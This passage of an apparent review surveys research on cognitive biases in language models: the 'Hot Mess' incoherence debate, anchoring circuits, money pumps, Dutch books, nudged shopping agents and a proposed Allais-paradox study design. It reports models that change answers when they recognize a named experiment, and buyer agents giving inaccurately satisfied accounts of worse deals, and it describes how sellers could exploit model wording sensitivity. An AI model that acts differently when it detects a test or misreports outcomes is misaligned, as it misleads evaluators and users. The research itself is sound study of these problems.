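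*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM on the forum LessWrong, objects that measuring incoherence as variance's share of the error ignores how large the error is. If a model's squared bias falls from 9 to 1 and its variance from 1 to 0.5, variance rises from 10 to 33 percent of the error, even though the model has become more accurate and less erratic. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent because its variance is zero.

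In the comments on the post, one of the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Another defended the main result, arguing that the point was to learn what the remaining errors look like as models improve. The paper now calls its measure "error-incoherence" rather than "incoherence", the term used in the conference abstract by Hägele and colleagues.

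*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* questions the comparison within each question. A long argument may make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one. In that case, the pattern would come from the questions, and we would learn little about the models from it. Comparing answers of equal accuracy doesn't rule this out. A third post, *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the single measure combines failures with different causes and remedies. The same problem would arise with gambles, where variance could come from sampling noise or from a mixture of consistent orderings.

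The findings about reasoning length therefore can't be applied to the classic problems. Choosing by expected payoff takes a short calculation that usually gives the same answer, while a model can make many different mistakes on a difficult science question. The methods are more useful. The minimum of 30 answers per question is three times what several studies of human-like bias collected. Hägele and colleagues had no correct answer from which to measure bias on open-ended safety questions, so they converted the answers to lists of numbers and measured only how much these varied. An experimenter could likewise measure the variance of answers to the disease problem without deciding which program is right.

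They also confirmed, with science questions and OpenAI's o4-mini, that combining several answers reduces the variance but not the bias.

### Tracing an anchor through a model

Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can look directly for the source of a bias. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, did this for anchoring in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each with and without instruction tuning. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine numbers as options. Before each question, the prompt mentioned a number from a slot machine. In the control version, a string of X's of the same length replaced that number.

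Low anchors lowered the average estimate and high anchors raised it in all four models, even after the researchers averaged over 20 random orders of the options. The tuned Qwen model's average moved the most, by 14 percent of the range of answers toward the low anchor and 20 percent toward the high one. The untuned Llama model's average moved about 4 percent of the range in each direction.

The researchers then looked for a *circuit*, a small set of connections between a model's components that carries the effect. They measured the effect by subtracting the model's score for the answer equal to the anchor from its score for the correct answer. An anchor lowers this difference. To test a proposed circuit, they used values from the control prompt in its connections and values from the anchored prompt everywhere else. If the difference returns to its control level, the circuit carries the anchor's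 influence.

Each model used much the same circuit for low and high anchors. About two-thirds of the most important 5 percent of connections were the same, and a circuit found with low anchors worked almost as well for high ones. This is good evidence that the shifts on different questions have a common cause, because a single small circuit would be unlikely to account for them if each were an unrelated reaction to the wording.

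The circuits transferred less well between the tuned and untuned versions of a model. In the untuned Qwen model, the top 5 percent of its own connections restored 92 percent of the difference for low anchors, while the connections that ranked highest in the tuned version restored only 29 percent. Tuning thus changed how the anchor influenced the answers, but not the direction of the effect.

That direction also depended on the number of options. With nine options, the tuned Qwen model moved toward both anchors on 66 percent of the questions, but with two options it did so on only 2 percent. With two options, its average estimate moved away from the anchors, by 42 percent of the range when the anchor was high. Because the effect reverses when there are fewer options, it does not fully meet the definition of a systematic bias, even if researchers can trace it through the model.

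A circuit is also weak evidence that a bias is human-like, because every stable tendency of a model has some internal cause, including a preference for the letter "A". In this experiment, the anchor was one of the nine answers, and the measure tracked the model's preference between that answer and the correct one. The circuit might make a model more likely to copy a number it has just read, as Llama 2 may have done in Valencia-Clavijo's experiment, rather than shift its answer partway toward that number, as people typically do.

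### Detecting and removing biases

*CogBias* looked for internal signs of bias in two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values, to distinguish prompts that encourage a bias from control prompts. It was right more than 99 percent of the time. But the control prompts began with an instruction to think carefully, and the probe had learned to detect that instruction. Its success even in the first of the model's 80 layers showed this, because the model could not have done much with the meaning of the text by then.

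In a second version, both prompts contained advice of the same length, one recommending a mental shortcut and the other warning against it. The probe was still right 97.8 percent of the time on average, which the researchers took as evidence that models represent the biases internally. However, the two kinds of advice use different words, so the probe may be detecting the advice rather than the bias. For biases of judgment, such as anchoring, its accuracy averaged 99.8 percent across the layers, so it must have been at least 85 percent even in the first layer, which is the same warning sign as before. A probe trained on one model also did no better than chance on the other.

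The researchers then tried to remove the biases by subtracting the difference between the two kinds of prompt from the model's internal values as it wrote its answers. At the best settings, this reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32 percent, but subtracting random values of the same size worked about as well. Subtracting the difference between the prompts was not reliably better in any of the eight combinations of model and type of bias, and in three the random values had a slightly larger effect.

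This control undermines the claim that the researchers found the source of the biases. Any sufficiently strong disturbance may disrupt a model's useful behavior along with its biases. In Qwen, the settings chosen for judgment biases also lowered average performance on 25 other tests by 19 percentage points.

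## Who can be exploited: the consistently biased or the erratic decision-maker

An opponent can exploit a stable bias because it is predictable, but an erratic decision-maker can be exploited too. The usual starting point is the *money pump*, an argument that people with circular preferences will pay repeatedly for nothing.

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the argument in 1955. In their example, an academic can become a full professor at $5,000 a year, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the higher rank when the salaries are $500 apart, but he would rather be an assistant professor than a full professor because the job pays $1,000 more. If he starts as an assistant professor, he would pay the head of department a small sum to become an associate professor, pay again to become a full professor, and pay a third time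 to return to his original job.

The argument assumes that the academic cares enough about each swap to pay for it and that his preferences do not change along the way. It also assumes that he judges each offer without looking ahead or remembering the earlier ones, and that somebody knows his preferences and controls what he is offered.

### Replies to the money pump

The philosopher Frederic Schick replied in 1986 that a person who sees what is going on can stop trading. Looking ahead also helps. If the academic knows that he would give up the full professorship for the assistant professorship, he will see that the second swap leads back to where he started. He prefers the associate professorship to the assistant professorship, so he pays once and keeps it.

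Wlodek Rabinowicz and Johan Gustafsson constructed money pumps that work even on people who look ahead. In one version, the academic can pay a fee to become a full professor now, or wait. If he waits, he can take the associate professorship for free, or wait again and then choose freely between the other two jobs. He knows he would choose the assistant professorship at the last step, so he would take the associate professorship at the second. He therefore pays the fee at the start to get the full professorship, although he could have had it for free by waiting twice. Edward McClennen argues that a rational person in such cases can make a plan and stick to it, which would at least save the fee.

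A language model that receives each offer in a new conversation can do none of this, because it has no record of the earlier offers and can't follow a plan across them. It can be exploited even if its preferences are consistent within each run. If different runs follow different rankings, three options can form a cycle in which each is chosen over the next in two-thirds of runs. A seller can then keep offering to swap the user's current option, for $1, for the one chosen over it in most runs. After 300 offers, the user has paid about $200 and still has one of the same three options.

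Economists have extended the idea to ordinary purchases. In *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026) give the example of a shopper who buys one unit of a good that costs $1 and two units of a good that costs $2. Later the prices swap, and the shopper again buys one unit of the cheaper good and two of the more expensive one. The two baskets cost $10 in total, but would have cost $8 if the shopper had bought them in the opposite order. A trader who buys them in the cheaper order and sells them to the shopper for $10 keeps the $2 difference.

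Lanier and colleagues also prove that, in the long run, a trader who knows only how often each price and each basket occurs profits as much as one who can predict every purchase. Suppose the shopper picks one of the two baskets at random each time. The shopper then pays $4.50 on average and the trader's average cost is $4, so the shopper still loses 50 cents per purchase, instead of $1.

A consistent person can also incur this kind of loss. Someone who buys 5 apples at $1 each and, after a pay rise, 10 apples at $2 each spends $25. Buying 10 at $1 and 5 at $2 would have saved $5, but it is reasonable to buy more apples after a pay rise.

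### A hundred offers

The same comparison works for swaps. Suppose an agent receives 100 offers, and it loses 5 on a bad swap and gains 5 on a good one. The table shows the average result for different ways of answering.

| How the agent answers | 100 bad offers | 50 bad and 50 good offers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts bad swaps, refuses good ones | −500 | −250 |
| Accepts everything | −500 | 0 |
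| Accepts half of all offers at random | −250 | 0 |
| Answers correctly 70% of the time | −150 | +100 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 |
| Always answers correctly | 0 | +250 |

The random agent breaks even with mixed offers because the good swaps make up for the bad ones. If an opponent chooses the offers, they will leave out the good ones, and the random agent will lose. The agent that refuses everything is as biased as the one that accepts everything, but no opponent can profit from it. A bias can be exploited only if it makes the agent accept a bad swap that an opponent can offer.

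An opponent can also choose the size of the offers. If the random agent accepts half of all swaps whatever they cost, it will lose 2,500 over 100 offers of swaps that cost it 50 each. Under the logit model, the agent accepts a swap less often the more it costs, which limits the loss. With a noise scale of 5, the opponent earns most from swaps that cost the agent about 6.40. The agent accepts 22 percent of them and loses about 139 over 100 offers. Doubling the noise scale doubles this maximum loss, even though the agent has no bias.

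### Games where unpredictability helps

Randomness protects a player whose opponent has to guess their next move. In matching pennies, two players each choose one of two actions, and one wants the actions to match while the other wants them to differ. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play a version in which the second player earns 1 unit for a match and 2 for a mismatch. If the first player mixes the two actions equally, the second earns 1.5 on average. If the first player always chooses the same action, the second can earn 2, a third more.

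Foster raised the first player's prize for matching on one of the two actions. The first player should still choose each action half the time, because the opponent can exploit any other mix. But with the largest prize, the models chose the more rewarding action in 95 to 99.7 percent of runs when they reasoned first. People did so 96 percent of the time in an earlier experiment.

Choices that look random can be predictable too. When neither action had a larger prize, Gemma 4 31B chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 runs as first player. It chose each action 50 percent of the time only because Foster had counterbalanced the order in which they were listed. An opponent who knew that order could have predicted every choice.

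Access to a random-number generator helped the models that used it. To estimate an opponent's profit, Foster chose the opponent's best response using half of a model's answers and tested it on the other half. Against four of the six models, the opponent would still have earned about 4 to 14 percent more than in equilibrium. Gemma used the generator in only 7 percent of the games with a raised prize.

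### What voting does to errors

A user can't choose the offers, but can run the model several times and follow the majority. If each run has a 30 percent chance of error and the runs are independent, the majority of five is wrong with probability

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.163

Voting therefore cuts a 30 percent error rate to 16 percent but raises a 70 percent error rate to 84 percent. In the example with 100 bad offers, voting reduces the first agent's loss from 150 to 82 and increases the second agent's loss from 350 to 418. With 25 runs instead of five, the error rates become about 2 and 98 percent.

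The same model may have a 30 percent error rate on some questions and 70 percent on others. If the two kinds of question are equally common, voting leaves the overall error rate at 50 percent. But it raises the success rate of an opponent who asks only the second kind from 70 to 84 percent.

Averaging a model's estimates removes the noise but not the bias, so if the model tends to overestimate what an item is worth, a seller can count on the overpayment.

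A test with probability forecasts shows how little repetition can help. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that makes a guaranteed profit from someone whose probabilities don't fit together. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's next return would fall in various ranges. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave two neighboring ranges probabilities of 40.00 and 38.33 percent, but the combined range 81.67 percent. A bettor could buy bets on the two parts for 78.33 cents and sell the combined bet for 81.67 cents, for a guaranteed profit of 3.34 cents.

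The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 percent of the amount staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 percent for Mistral Small 3.2. These figures measure incoherence, not trading returns, because nobody placed the bets. For GPT-OSS-120B, averaging five answers reduced the profit only modestly because 95 percent of its answers were identical in all five runs. Asking about all 14 ranges in one prompt nearly eliminated the profit.

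### Who writes the prompt, and who can ask again

Suppose a model accepts a bad swap with half of the possible wordings and refuses it with the other half. A researcher who draws wordings at random will see choices that look random. But a seller who writes the product page can test wordings on the same model beforehand and use one that works. The model then accepts every time and loses twice as much as it would with random wordings. The seller can therefore exploit sensitivity to wording as effectively as a consistent bias. Sellers can exploit sensitivity to option order in the same way, since they choose the order, whereas experimenters average over it.

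Changes in a prompt's wording can also make forecasts easier to exploit. Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant remarks to their prompts, such as that the user had drunk coffee that morning or that a phone battery was at 70 percent. Most of these remarks increased the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from GPT-OSS-120B, in some cases by a factor of about ten. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) tested four small open models with three answer formats in Russian and English. A model could be almost coherent within one format but not across two phrasings of the same question. A bettor could then buy at the lower probability and sell at the higher one. The problem was concentrated in certain questions. The overall median profit was below 5 percent for every model, but the largest model's median was 43 to 48 percent on comparisons of mountain heights and river lengths.

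When a model's answers vary between runs, asking repeatedly helps whoever decides which answer counts. Suppose a model wrongly accepts a bad swap in 30 percent of runs. A seller who can ask five times and needs only one acceptance succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. A user who follows the majority answer from the same five runs accepts the swap only 16 percent of the time. The seller's method works only if an acceptance is binding, a refusal is not, and the model doesn't remember refusing. A model that consistently refuses the swap can't be exploited this way.

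A bettor can also make a certain profit from noise in a model's forecasts by asking the same question repeatedly. If the model gives an event a 40 percent chance in one run and 50 percent in the next, and bets at those odds, the bettor can pay it 40 cents for a $1 contract on the event and sell the contract back for 50. In this case, averaging the forecasts does protect the model's user, as long as the model bets only at the average.

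### Experiments that measured losses

Most experiments on exploitation show only that a model's choices shift, which doesn't necessarily harm the user. Two recent experiments also measured what the model gained or lost.

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had language models haggle over 161 items from Craigslist, an online marketplace. In one condition, the researchers told the seller to open above its target price, and in another they also warned the buyer about this tactic. Each condition had 322 negotiations. The table gives the buyers' average losses compared with ordinary negotiations, as a share of the gap between the two sides' target prices.

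| Buyer | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 22% |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 28% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 | 29% | 14% |
| QwQ (reasoning model) | 18% | 0% |

For example, a GPT-4o seller had a target price of $2,550 for an apartment, and the buyer had a target of $1,530. They agreed on $2,150 when the seller opened at $2,550, and on $2,450 when it opened at $2,750.

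Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces anchoring. This is true of QwQ, which lost less to a high opening offer than Qwen2.5, the model it is built on, with or without a warning. But o1 lost about as much as GPT-4o unless it was warned. It got better prices than GPT-4o in all three conditions, so it was a better negotiator even when it was about as sensitive to the opening offer.

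These are measured losses, although no real money changed hands. It is less clear whether anchoring caused them, because a seller told to open high may also bargain harder afterward, and a high opening price can be reasonable evidence of what the seller will accept. A user would not have learned of the problem from the GPT-4o buyers' reports. In 32 of 50 negotiations that the researchers examined, the buyer reported more satisfaction after the seller opened high, although it paid more on average.

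In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) compared eight models with people in a game where players chose between baskets of hidden prizes and could spend points to see what was inside. A *nudge* is a change in how options are presented that influences choices without removing any option. When the nudge was to offer one basket as the default, people chose that basket 88 percent of the time, up from 51 percent without the nudge, while GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose it every time.

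Sensitivity to the default raised scores because the default was the basket with the most prizes. GPT-4o's average score rose from 162.7 to 179.5 points, while people's rose from 160.9 to 174.9. The best possible average was 183.6.

A different nudge lowered GPT-4o's scores. At the start of some games, the program recommended a randomly chosen basket and revealed its most plentiful prize. People took this basket 37 percent of the time, and the models took it 62 to 99 percent of the time. GPT-4o averaged 171.4 points without recommendations, about the same as people. No model averaged more than 158.9 with them, so GPT-4o lost at least 12.5 points per game, worth less than half a cent to a human player. People's scores hardly changed. Most of the other models scored below people even without recommendations, so the nudge does not fully explain their lower scores.

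### Shopping experiments that measured only choices

Experiments with shopping agents are closer to real use, but they usually have no measure of which product is better for the user. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between pairs of products in an online store, in more than 80,000 trials. The researchers added messages to one product's page, for example saying that it was a best seller or a top pick of the review site Wirecutter. Thirty people each made the same kind of choice for 50 pairs.

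| | Nudge, original products | Nudge, equal prices and ratings | Viewed first, original products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +37 points | +56 points | −9 points |
| GPT-4o | +31 points | +62 points | −10 points |
| GPT-5 | +13 points | +53 points | +17 points |
| o3 | +8 points | +48 points | +13 points |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +1 point | 0 points | +89 points |
| People | +10 points | not tested | +4 points |

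Cherep and colleagues conclude that the agents are far more susceptible than people. Their results for nudges are more mixed. On the original products, the only ones people saw, 9 of the 17 models reacted less to the nudges than people did. The effects were largest when products had equal prices and ratings, where a recommendation is one of the few reasons to choose one over the other. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", one of the most effective messages, also offers a real benefit.

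The position effects are harder to defend. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the product it viewed first so strongly that ratings and prices hardly mattered. A store that controls the order could sell it almost anything, although the experiment did not measure how much worse its purchases were. In six models that the researchers tested further, stating the user's preferences strongly affected the models' choices. When the prompt added that the user did not trust expert recommendations, the nudges had almost no influence.

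Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested whether reasoning protects agents from nudges. They ran 3,600 agents, based on six models, in a simulated grocery store with two products in each of six categories. Each product was the favored one equally often, so without a nudge the favored product's expected share of choices was 50 percent. Agents kept a preselected product an estimated 92 percent of the time without reasoning and 86 percent with extensive reasoning. But reasoning increased the share of agents that chose the product with the highest customer satisfaction from 96 to 98 percent.

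The averages combine models that behaved very differently. With reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48 percent of the time, down from 84 percent without it, so the default no longer had a clear effect. GPT-5.4 mini chose the product with the highest satisfaction 99 percent of the time, up from 91 percent.

Halimeh and colleagues interpret this to mean that reasoning redirects the agents' susceptibility instead of reducing it. However, a preselected box gives the agent little information about quality, while high customer satisfaction is a good reason to choose a product if the claim is true. A careful agent should therefore ignore the preselection but take the satisfaction claim into account. To show a loss, the experiment would have to attach the satisfaction claim to a product that was clearly worse for the user.

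### A simulated market

In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) cites further evidence of position effects. In the ACES shopping benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product from the top half of the listings 77 percent of the time. This is again a shift in choices, which would be harmless if the store listed the best products first.

Affonso's own study simulates what might happen if a store and its sellers learned to profit from such biases. The shopping agent is a formula that gives products bonuses for position, endorsements and manipulative descriptions, and the simulation contains no language models. When the store and the sellers both learn to maximize their profits, the agent's *consumer surplus*, the quality of the chosen product minus its price, falls from 0.303 to 0.191, or by 37 percent.

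The size of this loss depends on the assumptions. The formula gives a product up to 1.30 for being first on the list, but quality and price give the best of the six products an advantage of only 0.05 over the worst. The agent's own judgment therefore has little influence, so it does well when the store ranks products by quality and badly when the store sells the top positions.

Affonso also replaced the agent with one that chooses at random. The extra harm from the store and the sellers learning together disappeared, because there was no longer any bias to exploit. But based on the listed qualities and prices, a random chooser would have an average surplus of only about 0.14, so it would do worse than the exploited agent even though it can't be manipulated.

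## Experiments that could settle the question

Most experiments on the classic problems vary only one or two features of the prompt, so their results fit several explanations of the answers. One study could test all six explanations with new questions that have the same structure as Allais's. In one such question, a novelist receives two offers for the film rights to a book.

- Question 1: $800,000 for certain, or a 19% chance of $900,000, a 79% chance of $800,000 and a 2% chance of nothing.
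- Question 2: a 21% chance of $800,000, or a 19% chance of $900,000 (and otherwise nothing).

As in Allais's problem, the only change in question 2 is that both offers lose a 79% chance of $800,000, so expected utility theory requires the same preference in both questions. The prizes are large, hypothetical and close together because people show the Allais paradox most often under those conditions.

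The experimenters would write perhaps ten such stories and reword each one several times, keeping the prizes and probabilities the same. For each question, they would present the offers in both orders and with the labels both ways round, which makes four lists. The model would answer every list more than once, in a new conversation each time. In a separate condition, it would answer both questions in one conversation.

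Experiments should vary the top prize between stories. A model that calculates expected payoffs takes the riskier offer in both questions when the top prize is $900,000, and the safer offer in both when it is $870,000. If the choice share is 0 or 100 percent in both questions, a weak attraction to certainty would not show up.

About 300 people would answer the same questions twice, with other gambles in between. Half would see the same wording both times, and the other half would see new wording the second time. Changed answers in the first group would measure people's noise, and any extra changes in the second group would measure their sensitivity to wording. Researchers need these figures to tell whether a model that changes a tenth of its answers is more erratic than a person.

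### What each explanation predicts

In the table, the "shift" is the change from question 1 to question 2 in the share of choices that go to the safer offer. The predictions assume that people show the usual Allais pattern on these stories and that only one explanation applies.

| Explanation | Same prompt rerun | Question reworded | Order or labels changed | Question 1 replaced by question 2 | Both questions in one conversation | People answer the same questions |
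| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-like bias | shift recurs | shift keeps its direction | shift keeps its direction | safer offer loses share | usual violation outnumbers the reverse | same direction |
| Other systematic bias | shift recurs | shift keeps its direction | shift keeps its direction | safer offer gains share | reverse violation outnumbers the usual one | opposite direction |
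| Sampling noise | answers vary | share stays the same | share stays the same | share may move, but the majority does not flip | both violations occur | any match is accidental |
| Wording sensitivity | answers repeat | shift changes direction | shift stays the same | no shift on average over wordings | violations depend on the wording | match depends on the wording |
| Format artifact | answers repeat | choice still follows position or label | choice changes with position or label | no shift after counterbalancing | violations depend on the order | match depends on the order |
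| Mixture of orderings | answers vary | share stays the same | share stays the same | share stays the same | violations disappear | no shift to compare |

Some results would rule out an explanation. If the majority answer flips within a single wording after counterbalancing, sampling noise alone can't be the cause. A format artifact can't explain a shift that survives counterbalancing, and wording sensitivity can't explain a shift that is the same in every wording. A human-like bias is ruled out if the average shift is close to zero, if it changes direction between two independently written sets of wordings, or if people shift in the opposite direction. A systematic bias that isn't human-like is ruled out by either of the first two results, or if people shift in the same direction as the model.

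A reliable shift also rules out the explanation that the model's answers come from a mixture of expected-utility orderings, unless the question itself changes which ordering the model follows. Asking both questions in one conversation tests that exception. The mixture explanation fails if violations persist there. If they disappear, the model may only be repeating its first answer. To check this, experimenters can put the safer offer under different letters in the two questions and place other gambles between them.

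Real models will probably show several of these patterns at once, so the useful result is the size and consistency of each effect, such as a 20-point shift that keeps its direction in 45 of 50 wordings.

### How to spend 500 runs

Suppose an experimenter can afford 500 runs of each question and has to divide them between wordings and repeats. If b is the standard deviation of the choice share between wordings, and v is the variance of answers within a wording, then W wordings with n runs each give a standard error of

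SE = √(b²/W + v/(W × n))

If the between-wording standard deviation is 0.15 and the choice share is near 50 percent, the total variance is 0.25. Wording accounts for 0.15² = 0.0225 of that, which leaves 0.2275 for v.

| Wordings | Runs of each | Standard error of the choice share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 500 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.03 |
| 250 | 2 | 0.023 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.022 |

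Running the same wordings more times can't replace adding new wordings, because each wording shifts all of its runs in the same direction. With five wordings, the first term alone contributes 0.15/√5 = 0.067, even with a million runs of each.

The Allais effect is a difference between two choice shares, so its standard error is about 1.4 times that of a single share if wording affects the two questions independently. A true shift of 15 points would then be 1.5 standard errors with five wordings, which could easily be chance, but 3.5 with fifty.

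Each wording still needs several runs, because a single run can't separate noise from wording sensitivity. The four lists also have to appear equally often, so 62 wordings with eight runs each, which divide evenly among the lists, would be more practical than 50 with ten. The experimenters should spread these wordings over all the stories, because fifty versions of the novelist's choice would be weak evidence about other choices.

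Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, compared ways of sampling a fixed number of responses in a test of social stereotypes. They had eight models respond to 200 statements in hundreds of prompt templates, then drew samples of 200 responses per model. Samples from a single template differed from the model's overall bias score by 10.63 percentage points on average, compared with 1.86 for random samples from all the templates. Part of that gap comes from the tasks and roles that the templates assigned, not just their wording. In a comparison that better isolated the effect of wording, answers changed in 10.5 percent of cases across three equivalent wordings and in 6.3 percent across three identical prompts. Sampling across templates would help for the same reason in tests with gambles, though the size of the benefit may differ.

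### Temperature, pooling and the analysis plan

When a model answers directly with one letter, a low temperature can make a small shift look much larger, as in the voting dilemma, but it does not change which option the model favors. A flip in the favored option within one wording is therefore more reliable than the size of the shift.

Temperature 1 is a sensible default because it samples from the model's own probabilities, while temperature 0 hides the noise the study is supposed to measure. With reasoning models, chance also affects the reasoning before the answer, so even the direction of the effect might depend on the temperature. Experimenters should test those models at the temperature people actually use.

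Researchers should also analyze each model separately. If one model shifts 30 points in the human direction and another shifts 30 points the other way, the pooled shift is zero even though both are systematically biased. Pooling can also produce a flip in preference that no single model shows, just as pooling cautious and bold people can. Counting how many models show each pattern avoids both problems, but several models from one developer are not independent evidence.

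This design needs a pilot study to choose the prizes, but it can still be preregistered. Vaccaro recommends staged plans that state in advance how pilot results will change the next stage. For example, the experimenters might commit to raising the top prize by half if a model takes the safer offer in more than 90 percent of pilot runs. They should also specify how they will combine results across wordings. The average shift is relevant to ordinary users, while the shift under the worst wording matters more if an opponent writes the prompt.

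### Models that recognize the test

A new story keeps a model from copying a memorized answer, but the model may still recognize the type of experiment and give the result that psychologists expect. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this by sometimes telling models which experiment they were in. The framing test ran gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, at temperature 0.7 on the disease problem and on a new, non-medical story with the same structure.

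When the prompt did not name the experiment, the share of answers choosing the sure option differed by only 2 percentage points between the gain and loss versions of either story. When the prompt named it, the difference was 62 points for the disease problem and 79 for the new story, compared with about 50 in people. Memory of the original numbers can't explain why the effect was larger in the new story. The model may have learned what a framing experiment is supposed to find and answered to match.

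Social conformity showed a similar pattern. Scripted participants unanimously gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of some lines. The same model never followed them when the experiment was unnamed, but did so in 83 percent of trials when it was named, sometimes after stating the right answer. Two Llama models almost never followed them in either case, so naming does not affect every model this way. Naming did not explain anchoring either. The anchor had no effect on general-knowledge questions. For invented quantities, gpt-oss-120B nearly always gave the anchor as its answer, whether or not the experiment was named. The anchor is the only information available about an invented quantity, so using it may be reasonable.

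When the prompt didn't name the experiment, the model took the sure option almost every time in both versions of the framing problem, so the test could not have detected a moderate framing effect. A more attractive gamble would have made a better test. Bose also used only one story of each kind and acknowledges that the experiment's name may work as an instruction. The suggested remedy is to give some prompts a wrong name.

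The Allais study could use three versions of each prompt: one that names no effect, one that mentions the Allais paradox and one that presents the questions as a study of anchoring. If the usual violation of expected utility theory appears only with the correct name, the model is probably reproducing a known result. If it appears in all three versions, recognition is a less likely explanation, though the model may still recognize the problem without its name. The experimenters can ask the model afterward what the questions were testing, but a model may recognize a problem without saying so.

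A separate experiment could test whether models are imitating people. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) told models how people had supposedly chosen in a set of coin-toss lotteries before asking the models to choose, and described the experiment as having either 10,583 participants or 43. In the Allais study, some prompts could report that most people chose the riskier offer in question 1, and others that most chose the safer one. If a model follows the reported majority in both cases, it is responding to reports of people's choices, and its usual violations may come from such reports too.

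### The studies that come closest

Mikaelson and colleagues came closest to the repeated trials and varied wordings needed. But all their gambles had even odds, which can't reveal an Allais effect and, as they acknowledge, may not show how models weight probabilities. They also did not give the gambles to people.

Chawla and colleagues came closest to testing for a mixture of orderings, but none of their four tasks can test expected utility. Their human data came from existing collections, so nobody retested the same people. Ge and colleagues gave people and models the same gambles but left out half of each Allais-type problem. Of these researchers, only Bose controlled for naming the experiment, but he took the human figures from earlier studies and ran the framing test on a single model.

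Retesting 300 people would probably be a bigger obstacle to combining these designs than the cost of running the models. Asking two questions in 62 wordings each, with three ways of naming the experiment and eight runs of each combination, takes 2,976 runs per model, plus about 500 conversations that contain both questions. Gan and colleagues collected far more, about 80,000 responses per model.

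### What behavior alone cannot reveal

A model that passes every test and shows a stable Allais effect in the human direction would have a systematic bias relative to expected utility, the standard set in advance. The tests would not show whether the model is making a mistake. It might value money as expected utility allows but have an irrational attraction to certainty. It might value certainty for its own sake, as Allais thought a prudent person could, and choose without error. It might even prefer less money and be consistently wrong about how to get it.

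Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior can't settle this. They describe a chooser by a reward function R, which says what it values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behavior and includes all its biases. The behavior in every possible situation is the policy π. Their theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that

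p(R) = π

To prove this, let p be the planner that ignores R and always produces π. Any behavior is therefore compatible with any values. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that even a perfectly rational chooser leaves some ambiguity, because several reward functions can lead to the same behavior. Observing a rational chooser in enough different situations can remove much of that ambiguity, but more situations don't help if the planner may be irrational in any way at all.

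Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the rewards. They show that some absurd explanations are almost as short as possible, such as one in which the chooser values nothing and follows a fixed policy. Reversing the signs of both the rewards and the planner in an explanation gives another of nearly the same length, in which the chooser wants the opposite and always fails.

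A less formal argument is that the sensible explanation is longer because it has to specify details, such as why anchoring affects prices for chocolate more than for wine. This is the weakest step, because a sensible explanation could be long and still be the shortest way to produce the behavior, just as the laws of physics are complicated but may be the shortest account of what happens. The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss, since the two lengths are so close that the choice between them could depend on the programming language.

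Further assumptions are therefore needed. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) start by assuming that a chooser plans the same way in similar tasks. This is not enough, because the reversed explanation still fits, so they also assume either that the chooser is close to optimal or that its rewards are known in some of the tasks. In simulations, learning the biases this way worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network that imitated the planner introduced errors larger than the gain.

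The Allais study could include questions with an obvious answer, such as a choice between a 21 percent and a 19 percent chance of winning $800,000. If the model prefers more money, its mistakes on these questions measure its noise and format habits, and the experimenters could correct the Allais answers for both. The correction may be too small, because people make more errors when options are closer in value, and models may too.

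Other results differ on how much such assumptions help. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) finds that preferences can remain ambiguous even when researchers know the kind of irrationality involved, in this case an unusual way of discounting the future. By contrast, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) finds that, under mild conditions, the error in the inferred preferences grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the chooser, so an approximately correct account of a bias can be good enough. *Human irrationality* (2021) adds that a bias can reveal more about preferences than rational behavior would, if researchers model it correctly.

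Examining how a choice is computed provides evidence that behavior alone can't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice calls in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident manner, that he will win. She calls in both cases, but a program that computes the odds from the cards differs internally from one that computes them from Bob's behavior. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that a language model can likewise reproduce a human pattern through a different process, so prompting alone provides weak evidence of what the model represents.

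The programs in the poker example have readable variable names, though one has to trust that the names mean what they seem to mean. A language model's internal values have no such names, so researchers first have to establish what those values represent, which proved difficult in the *CogBias* experiments.
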